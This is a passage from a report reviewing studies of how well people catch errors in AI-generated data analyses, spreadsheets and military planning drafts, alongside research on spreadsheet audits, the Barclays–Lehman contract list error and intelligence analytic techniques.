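A reader can spot the price flaw by comparing the answer with the request. The missing variables, like the trucks' return fuel, are not in the text, so the reader has nothing to object to. Overlooking the holidays is more troubling, since people in marketing know that holidays affect sales. Virk and Liu conclude that the participants struggled to apply what they knew, or simply to think critically, when the setting was technical and unfamiliar. A transport officer reading a page about road space and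 passing times could similarly forget to ask about lights.

Some of the criticisms were wrong. One manager objected that the model should have used more data for testing than for training, the reverse of normal practice. Virk and Liu don't report how common such mistaken criticisms were, and none of the eight answers was free of flaws, so the study can't show whether these readers would have rejected good work.

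In a follow-up, 18 new people each judged eight answers that the model had rewritten as separate numbered steps. Half of the answers also listed two alternatives to each step, such as another way to measure a forecast's accuracy. With steps alone, eight of nine people noticed that the model had tested only one price, compared with five of the ten who had read the original version. With steps and alternatives, four of nine noticed. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap like the one between eight of nine and five of ten about one time in seven. Testing only one price was also the only flaw for which the steps made a substantial difference, and researchers who compare many flaws will usually find one large gap by chance.

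The alternatives were often too technical for readers to evaluate. People who saw them still found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, but those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Considering other options may make readers think harder, though Virk and Liu treat this as early evidence.

### Assumptions that the user can edit

A checker who disagrees with an assumption needs a way to change it. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues built two tools that show the model's assumptions and let the user edit them. The first works in phases, listing the relevant data columns with an assumption about each, then a plan, then the code for the whole task. The second works in steps, each pairing a few assumptions with the code that applies them. The researchers compared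 both with a chat tool that attempted the whole task at once and then took follow-up requests.

Eighteen people who knew Python and regularly analysed data did two tasks with each tool. The researchers chose and altered the data so that the AI would always go wrong, and without help it failed all ten test runs of every task on every tool. Each task contained two problems. For example, when asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, the AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and misread the ratings column. Similar misreadings caused most of the wrong answers in the benchmark tests.

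The participants knew that their job was to find the mistakes. When they said they had finished a task, a researcher checked the result and gave a hint if a problem remained.

| | Chat | Phases | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Declared finished with an error left in | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Not solved within 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time for solved tasks | 9 min | 11 min | 10 min |

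The second row is the study's closest measure of missed errors. The drop from 13 to 8 would be a worthwhile improvement if it were real, but the researchers' test did not distinguish it from chance. If the true rates were 36 and 22 percent, an experiment would need about 165 independent attempts per tool to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and this one had 36. The study therefore leaves open whether editable assumptions help people find errors.

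The ratings were much clearer. People felt more in control with both new tools and found it easier to check the AI's work and to step in when it went wrong. They did not feel more successful, and they found the amount of information in the phase tool overwhelming. Kazemitabaar and colleagues report a gain in perceived control and leave measuring actual control to later work. Unlike the chat tool, the new tools also had a side panel where users could ask questions about the data without disturbing the main task, so the editable assumptions may not fully explain the ratings.

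Participants' comments suggest that feeling in control can make people check results either more or less. One said that being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical, whereas in the chat tool they would "just go with it". Another felt less need to validate the result because they had already inspected each step. But these inspections didn't catch everything, since people using the step tool still declared eight tasks finished too early.

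Showing a summary of the data beside the assumptions might help people check them. One task asked for popular dramas with a single genre, but some dramas had the genre "Unknown". One participant spotted this in the summary and changed the assumption to deal with it. A staff could similarly place each assumption next to the record it concerns, so that "all 120 vehicles will move" appears beside a vehicle return with four breakdowns.

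### Approving a plan

Some agents show the user a plan before starting work, so an officer could approve the method for a march calculation before any figures exist. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. In the study, 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5 to carry out six everyday requests in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws.

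About half of the participants (127 people) could not edit the plans. The table shows how many of them trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The last column shows how often the outcome was correct when the agent did everything by itself.

| Request | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
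| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | Sound | 96% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87 percent of people trusted the flawed plans and 87 percent trusted the sound ones, so reading the plans did not help them tell the two apart. Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake, since the credit-card plan usually worked. The clearest mistake was trusting the currency-exchange plan, which put both exchanges into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it always left one exchange out.

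People did better after seeing the agent carry out the plan: 16 percent had distrusted the exchange plan, but 46 percent distrusted the result. More than half still accepted a result with a missing transaction, but the increase is large and consistent with the live-display study, where people judged actual results better than descriptions of a method. For the column, it is therefore probably better to show an officer the arrival time of each group than to ask them to approve "calculate the passing time".

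The other 121 people could edit the plans. On the currency exchange, this raised the share of correct outcomes from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But people also made correct plans worse, and on the alarm request the share of correct outcomes fell from between 89 and 95 percent to between 75 and 82 percent. Editing did not improve how well people's trust matched the quality of the plan, and it took more mental effort.

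Letting people check, correct and approve each action helped on the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It raised the share of correct trips from 6 to 23 percent.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues studied a plan mode for spreadsheets, which Microsoft has since added to Excel's AI assistant. The agent asks questions about anything unclear in the request, then shows a plan of at most seven short steps. The user can edit the plan, or run part of it to see how it turns out. Twenty-four regular spreadsheet users each did one task with the plan mode and one with an agent that started work at once. They made budgets and schedules, or used a table of data to choose a holiday or a film.

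The finished workbooks were similar, and nearly everyone was satisfied with both. Yet people preferred the plan mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly on the screen, although 14 praised the ability to do so. Kumar and colleagues conclude that controls can be valuable even when people don't use them. That may be true of a household budget, but an officer gains nothing from feeling in control of a fuel estimate if the feeling comes from a control that went unused.

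The tasks had no right answers, so the study could not measure whether people caught errors. The plans also left out low-level details by design. A plan for the column might contain the step "work out the travel time from the distance and speed", which an officer could approve without learning that the speed was a daylight figure.

The agent's questions look more promising. People answered 88 of the 99 it asked, and they gave 37 percent of their new requirements in those answers. An officer could answer "Will the drivers use lights?" in a second, but the agent would have to ask it.

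### Building the workbook in steps

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, an Excel agent that pauses after each change to the data or the logic. At each pause, it shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and fills, and an explanation. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, Pista rebuilds them and keeps the old version for comparison.

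Sixteen people, most of them graduate students and the rest financial analysts, did one task with Pista and one with a version of the same agent without these features. Each task had five requirements, such as looking up prices for a list of products and removing duplicates with different capitalization.

| | Pista | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |

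People rated Pista as significantly more helpful, easier to follow and easier to control. When asked what the agent had done, they also gave fuller explanations, saying more about the formulas and the reasons for them.

Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the number of issues found. Over 16 sessions, the averages amount to 34 issues with Pista and 28 with the plain agent. This difference could easily be chance, because if each issue were equally likely to be found with either tool, 62 issues would split at least that unevenly more than half the time.

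The count is also a poor measure of what people noticed, because it includes issues that the tool itself flagged. Before it starts, Pista lists decisions that the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values, and five participants said they would have missed discrepancies without this list. That help is useful, but it comes from the software rather than from closer reading by the user. The researchers also did not plant a fixed set of errors, so the share that people found is unknown. With either tool, the finished workbooks failed to meet nearly half of the requirements.

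Participants said they caught errors they would not have found by reviewing a finished sheet, and the researchers take this as evidence for involving people during the work. The claim may be true, but it rests on interviews. One participant said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" because they trusted Pista more. Only 6 of the 16 used the display of formulas and cell ranges, the feature closest to what an auditor would want.

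*TableTalk* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly what happens when people don't test. TableTalk is an agent that guides the user through building a spreadsheet, suggesting three possible next steps at each stage. Twenty people used it for one task and Excel's own 2024 AI assistant for another, with 15 minutes for each. The researchers made the tasks too long to finish so that they could compare the quality of partial work.

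Six other spreadsheet users then compared 60 pairs of sheets without knowing which tool had produced which, and preferred the TableTalk sheet 42 times. Its clearest advantage was polish. Half of the comments about the correctness of TableTalk's sheets were negative, compared with 63 percent for the other assistant's. The evaluators found formula errors in sheets from both tools, and the people who built the sheets had done very little testing with either. With TableTalk, they spent on average almost two minutes less per task on thinking or checking. Liang and colleagues count this as a saving in effort, but where sheets contain undetected errors, it may also mean that people checked less.

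One participant wanted the sheet to show "Excellent" for a top grade. TableTalk wrote this formula:

`=IF(SUM(B2:H2)=100, "Excellent", SUM(B2:H2))`

The new formula shows "Excellent" only when the marks in the row add up to exactly 100, and otherwise shows the total. The task defined "Excellent" as a weighted average of at least 95 percent. The numbers on the screen stayed the same, so the participant didn't realise that the formula had changed, and kept repeating the request instead of opening the cell. Entering a student with 97 percent, the kind of test ICAEW recommends, would have exposed the error.

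### Which aids helped people find errors

| Aid | Study | Errors | Users' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live display of values | *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* | All six failed checks were in the group without it | Checking took less mental effort |
| Numbered steps | Virk and Liu | Helped with one obvious flaw, possibly by chance | Not compared |
| Editable assumptions | Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 8 and 10 missed, against 13 with chat; could be chance | More control, easier checking |
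| Editable plan | He and colleagues | No better at telling good plans from bad | More effort, no more trust |
| Plan mode | Kumar and colleagues | Not measured | Preferred on most questions |
| Pauses after each step | Sabouri and colleagues | 2.12 found against 1.75; could be chance | More helpful, more control |
| Guided building | Liang and colleagues | Errors left with both tools | 14 of 20 preferred it |

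The live display has the best evidence of improving detection, but that evidence comes from six failures. The tools people approved of most gave them more ways to direct the work, but none clearly made people better at finding errors. Such tools may still have an effect, because most of the studies were too small to detect a moderate one, and Kumar and colleagues didn't look for it.

None of these studies gave the same errors to experts and novices, so the table also can't show how much the results depend on what the user knows. Reading formulas and code does take technical skill. One of Kazemitabaar and colleagues' participants said that "you have to know how to code" to check the output, and 13 of the 18 had the tool explain pieces of code to them. Such explanations can make up for a lack of programming knowledge but not of subject knowledge.

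In the study by He and colleagues, people who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging whether to trust the results, but no better or worse at judging the plans. Some of Virk and Liu's participants used the alternatives much better than others, and neither their years of work nor the time they spent explained the difference.

Several of Virk and Liu's participants asked for concrete results, such as a chart of the forecasts, in place of a statistical score they couldn't interpret. People can apply their subject knowledge more easily to figures they see in their own work. A logistics officer may not know whether `passing_min` should be 37, but could judge whether the sixth group can reach the crossing at 2350 if the first arrives at 2315. An experiment could give officers the same faulty march calculation, showing some the formulas and others a table of arrival times,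 and compare how many in each group send it back.

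## Evidence from spreadsheet audits, intelligence analysis and staff exercises

In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) asked 113 MBA students to look for eight errors planted in a one-page spreadsheet. Some students could see the formulas, and others saw only the results. The students found about half of the errors, and those with the formulas did no better than those without. Printing each formula in small type under its result didn't help them find more, although it seemed to reduce false alarms.

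That is discouraging for the third design, which depends on people reading the formula behind a figure. Spreadsheet users have always been able to click on a cell and see its formula, so the errors in spreadsheets that people wrote give some idea of how much a visible calculation helps by itself.

### Errors in working spreadsheets

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, combined six sets of audits covering 85 spreadsheets that organisations were already using. Commercial audit firms did most of the work, which typically took several days per spreadsheet. The auditors found errors in 94 percent of the spreadsheets.

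Few spreadsheet cells are wrong. The audits that counted cell errors found them in 1.2 to 2.5 percent of cells, and in 14 laboratory studies, 967 people building spreadsheets alone got 3.9 percent of their cells wrong on average. But a final result depends on many cells, so small risks add up, as they do over 20 assumptions. At 3.9 percent per formula, the five formulas in the column's march program would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error. For a result that depends on 100 formulas, the chance is 98 percent.

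Many of these errors may not matter. For *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on financial reporting, Panko interviewed the heads of two audit practices, and both gave figures suggesting that about 5 percent of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". This estimate rests on two people's impressions, but it is far below the audits' 94 percent, even though several of those audits reported only serious errors.

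Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) trained students and recent graduates to audit 50 working spreadsheets from sources that included consulting companies, a bank and a state agency. They describe the method in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*. An audit took 3.25 hours on average. The auditors found 483 separate errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets, affecting 1.79 percent of all formulas. The most common error, with 182 cases, was a number typed into a formula.

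Only 13 of the 483 errors were omissions. In experiments where people built a spreadsheet from written instructions, omissions made up 31 percent of the errors in one study and 53 percent in another, though confusing instructions inflated the second figure. Those researchers could compare each spreadsheet with the correct solution. Powell's auditors had no contact with the people who built the spreadsheets, so they probably couldn't see most of what was missing. Users may also have found some omissions while working with the spreadsheets. A low count of omissions in an audit is weak evidence that nothing is missing. An auditor with only the march workbook would have the same difficulty with the bridge.

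The most productive tool was a map of each sheet that marked every cell as a label, a number or a formula and showed which formulas were copies. It led the auditors to 44 percent of the errors and raised few false alarms. A typed "2352" at the end of a row of calculated arrival times would stand out on such a map. The program's automatic tests led to another 34 percent of the errors, but 90 percent of their warnings were false and they missed 64 percent of the faulty cells.

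Powell and colleagues found that changing the inputs and watching the outputs was fairly ineffective, though they had expected it to work well too. This was partly because they couldn't tell the inputs from the other numbers in many spreadsheets. The test, which ICAEW recommends, therefore works best on workbooks that keep their inputs together.

### How many errors inspectors find

Panko reports an average error detection rate of 60 percent across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Detection rates varied widely between errors. In one study with 14 planted errors, experienced developers found half of them less than 40 percent of the time and three of them less than 10 percent. Fewer than 60 percent of the participants caught even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14.

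Powell and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Galletta in which people with accounting expertise found more spreadsheet errors, while those with spreadsheet expertise were only faster at finding them. If that holds for march tables, a transport officer who is slow with Excel may be a better checker than an Excel expert who has never moved a column of vehicles.

In an experiment by Panko, people working alone caught 63 percent of the errors in a spreadsheet, and teams of three caught 83 percent. A team would have caught 95 percent if every error were equally easy to find and its members missed errors independently. The shortfall suggests that an error one person misses is often hard for the others to find too. Even so, teams improved most on the hardest errors.

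Panko argues that users should inspect spreadsheets the way software companies inspect code. The team first goes through the code line by line so that everyone understands what each part is for. Its members then search separately for errors, for no more than an hour and at no more than about 100 lines an hour, and combine their findings. At that pace, one person could read the column's 12-line program in about seven minutes. The median workbook in the audits by Powell and colleagues had between 105 and 193 distinct formulas, depending on how the software counted them, which would take one or two hours. These times are only a guide, because nobody has established the right pace for spreadsheets, but they suggest that a night-time staff could properly inspect a small workbook but not a large one. They also suggest that a model that easily produces long workbooks can produce more than anyone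 will inspect.

Most of the experiments behind these detection rates used errors that the researchers had invented. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) criticises the earlier studies for not ensuring that planted errors matched real ones in type, frequency and visibility. It instead used 97 errors that people had made while building 44 spreadsheets. A test for staff officers would likewise have to use mistakes that language models make in estimates.

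### The Barclays contract list

Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, declared bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Three days later Barclays agreed to buy some of its American assets, and the court needed a list of the contracts that Barclays would take over. IT World Canada reports the timetable from a court motion by Cleary Gottlieb, Barclays' law firm. At 7:48 p.m. on 18 September, Barclays sent the firm a spreadsheet with almost 1,000 rows and more than 24,000 cells. The firm had to convert it into a PDF and get it onto the court's website before midnight, and sent the PDF at 11:37 p.m.

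The spreadsheet also contained 179 contracts that Barclays did not want, which were marked "N" in one column and kept in hidden rows. A first-year lawyer who didn't know about the marks or the hidden rows was tidying the sheet for printing. The rows were unevenly spaced, so the lawyer resized all of them at once, according to the affidavit quoted in *Hidden spreadsheet rows hit Barclays with toxic Lehman contracts* (Stokdyk, 2008). This revealed the hidden rows. The lawyer had also removed several columns that the final document didn't need, which may be how the marks disappeared. In the PDF, the 179 contracts looked like all the others.

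The sale closed on 22 September with the wrong list. According to Above the Law's *The Case For Sleep*, either Barclays or its lawyers noticed the mistake on 1 October. Barclays posted a corrected list and notified the other parties to the contracts. Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets* reports that Barclays then had to ask the court to confirm that the 179 contracts were not part of the deal.

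No calculation was wrong, and anyone who unhid the rows would have seen the "N" marks. But the person who prepared the final document didn't know that there were hidden rows or what "N" meant. Counting the contracts would still have caught the error, because the PDF had 179 more than the visible rows of the sheet Barclays had sent.

A claim list can lose its warnings in the same way. Suppose an officer pastes the list of claims about a vehicle column onto a briefing slide and deletes the "Kind" and "Source" fields to save space. "The column can keep up 30 km/h in the dark" then appears beside "The column has 120 vehicles" as though both were facts. Someone has to check the version that the commander will read, even if the working copy passed its check.

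*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) shows that such cases keep happening. It classifies 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry and moving data caused 71 of them. Twelve involved information that the file contained but did not display, and eight of those date from 2020 or later. In the most serious, hidden rows in a 2022 UK Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants, and the government set up a secret resettlement programme for those judged to be in danger. Since the collection contains only failures that became public, it can't show how common they are, and the rise may partly reflect more reporting.

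To stop such leaks, Thorne and Collins recommend sending a PDF or a plain data file instead of the workbook, so that recipients get only what the sender can see. That would have helped the Ministry of Defence. At Cleary Gottlieb, however, preparing the PDF exposed the rows, so someone still needs to compare the result with the original, even when the format is safe.

Another of their cases concerns an assumption that nobody wrote down. In 2026 the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, was about 37 metres too short because the spreadsheet of starting barrier positions contained a figure that experienced staff had known to correct by hand. After they left, nobody made the correction. Headquarters also lose experienced staff, because officers move to new posts every few years. An entry in an assumption register could remain after they leave, but someone who knows about the correction would have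 to record it first.

For ordinary errors, Thorne and Collins mainly recommend comparing the result with something independent of the spreadsheet. In their example, Sutter County in California received about $105 million in state education money instead of $25 million because one row in a file had shifted. The county didn't need to see a formula to notice the excess, and it returned the extra $80 million. A staff's record of earlier night marches would provide the same kind of check on an estimate.

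### Writing out the reasoning in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have tried to make analysts' reasoning easier to inspect. ICD 203 requires analysts to separate assumptions from information, and agencies also teach "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures for putting an argument on paper. In one of them, analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists possible explanations and items of evidence in a table, marks how well each item fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop analysts from collecting only the evidence that supports their first idea.

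In a 2016 review for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that US agencies had promoted these techniques but made little effort to test whether they worked. In a small pilot study, intelligence reports that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications than other reports did. This suggests the techniques may help reduce omissions, which few layouts address, but it isn't evidence that the reports were right more often. Analysts who use the techniques may also simply be more thorough.

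Dhami, Belton and Mandel published a more direct test in 2019. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without analysis of competing hypotheses on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the probability of each answer. The analysts wrote down their reasoning as they worked. Those who had learned the technique did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. In a related 2018 paper, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts without the technique were slightly more accurate, and that combining several analysts' estimates improved accuracy considerably.

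The experiment involved only fifty analysts and one type of problem, so it is not conclusive, and the technique is more elaborate than a list of assumptions. But it shows that people may fill in a form without doing the thinking it is meant to prompt. The risk is probably greater with an AI-drafted estimate, because the model fills in the form and the officer only reads it.

### Language models in planning exercises

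US officers have published several accounts of planning with language models. The one with the most detail on errors is by three captains who served on a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their article for West Point's Modern War Institute describes how a plans officer talked through an operation for 20 minutes while software transcribed it. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The staff also used AI to pull tasks and deadlines out of the division's order and to build timelines. The staff completed three full orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains consider much faster than most brigades.

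The drafts contained wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (map lines that mark an advance) and names for control measures that did not exist in the original order. Some time and distance calculations were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The sixty-truck draft had a similar error, an arrival time an hour too early. The captains don't say whether a program or the model produced those times, and they describe no claim lists or visible formulas. The section chiefs found the errors because they refused to treat AI drafts as checked. The captains credit training and discipline, which is plausible. But they list only errors that somebody caught, so the detection rate is unknown.

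In a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College, a missing consideration took longer to surface. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that one team asked Donovan, a system running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources, which the players realised half an hour into the game. Even then one of them deferred to the system, saying "The machine said it was okay", and the team nearly lost because of the delay. The players discovered this instance of the return-fuel problem during play, which would be too late in an operation.

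In another exercise that month, students drafting a response to a Chinese cyber-attack left Taiwan out of their proposals, and the model's output didn't mention it either. The lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about the unforeseen, though they call their evidence anecdotal. One exercise with a 2024 model is too little evidence for that conclusion, and the students overlooked Taiwan too. The exercise is better evidence for having plans reviewed by someone who didn't help write them.

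### When the inputs were visible

At the Army's Command and General Staff College, a staff used a model to judge the outcome of each turn in a wargame, as Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes. In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model's verdict was that the battalion would keep 75 percent of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40 percent. The staff thought this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's explanation referred to fully available air and artillery support and to the effects listed in doctrinal tables. The officers then realised that they had been assuming, without saying so, that the support would have little effect. They reran the turn with different inputs:

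| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

This is the sensitivity test from the column's assumption register, and here it revealed an assumption the staff held. It is the clearest case in these accounts of visible assumptions improving a discussion. The article treats the reruns as proof that the model's logic was sound, but they show only that its answer moves in the expected direction when the support gets weaker. To confirm the 75 percent figure, the staff would have needed a separate calculation or a record of similar fights. The model also favoured the friendly side in other turns when the staff gave it very detailed instructions, and the officers had to step in.

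Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, reports a different weakness in the drafts that models produced for real campaign planning at US Forces Japan. The drafts were coherent and defensible, but their tidy structure hid the fact that nobody had made certain choices, such as which objective should come first. Denzel has seen staffs treat such drafts as decisions. The planners found it more useful to ask for several rival descriptions of the command's role and look for where each failed. Similarly, Zhu, Truong and colleagues found in their tests that comparing alternative answers made reasoning easier to judge. Denzel wants staffs to show commanders an AI draft together with an analysis of where it fails, which is closer to Marshall's branch plans than to a bare list of assumptions.

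### Who checks, and against what

Planners may turn to a model most when they are least able to check it. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report on four exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which some students had access to a language model. Students used it more when working outside their own field. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when playing a logistics or information planner. Students working within their specialty often found that the model added nothing new. Seeking help with unfamiliar work is reasonable, but the person reading the fuel estimate may not know what a fuel estimate should contain.

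In a later exercise at the Command and General Staff College, a language model played the corps headquarters above a division staff of 61 students. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that one person ran that headquarters, a medical service officer with limited experience of targeting and reconnaissance. The model wrote intelligence updates, estimates of enemy losses and guidance for the division. Summaries averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. The article presents this as a gain in depth, but also warns of long, shallow products and errors that look plausible. It does not report a count of errors or who checked the summaries.

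The organisers also fed the model's summaries back into the system as reference material for the next day's products. This does little harm in a training scenario, where the events are fictional, but in a real operation a claim about enemy losses could cite the model's own estimate from the day before. A checker who followed the link would find matching text but no independent evidence for the claim. A source column therefore has to show whether each document came from a person, a sensor or a model.

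None of these six accounts shows whether visible claims, assumptions or formulas help. Nobody planted errors, so the number of missed errors is unknown. At Fort Polk, no second staff worked on the same order without AI, and the wargame staff compared two ways of instructing a model rather than two ways of presenting its output. The 23 hours per order include everything from planning to writing, with no separate figure for checking. The Marine college relied on surveys and vendor usage data, which show how often students used the tool but not whether its answers were right.

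Staff exercises would be a good place to fill these gaps. Controllers already feed planned events into the simulation, so they could also add a few faulty figures to the drafts. The Fort Polk errors would suit this well because a model made them in real staff work, which addresses the criticism that researchers choose errors arbitrarily. Two staff groups could check the same drafts in different layouts while an observer recorded what each group caught and how long it took.

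### Official guidance

The Fort Polk captains link careful checking to the Department of Defense's framework for responsible AI, which they say requires AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people to remain accountable for their use. These requirements apply to systems, and a system could meet them and still produce an estimate that lists no assumptions and shows no arithmetic. ICD 203's rule on assumptions comes closer to addressing this, but it applies only to intelligence analysts.

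The captains expect that FM 5-0, the Army's planning manual, will eventually need a chapter on AI. Until then, they want each unit to write its own rules before adopting the tools. The rules would establish one authoritative source of information, control versions, and name a person to validate each type of product. Naming a validator would at least settle who opens the march workbook, and a unit could also require the validator to record which inputs they checked and against which source.
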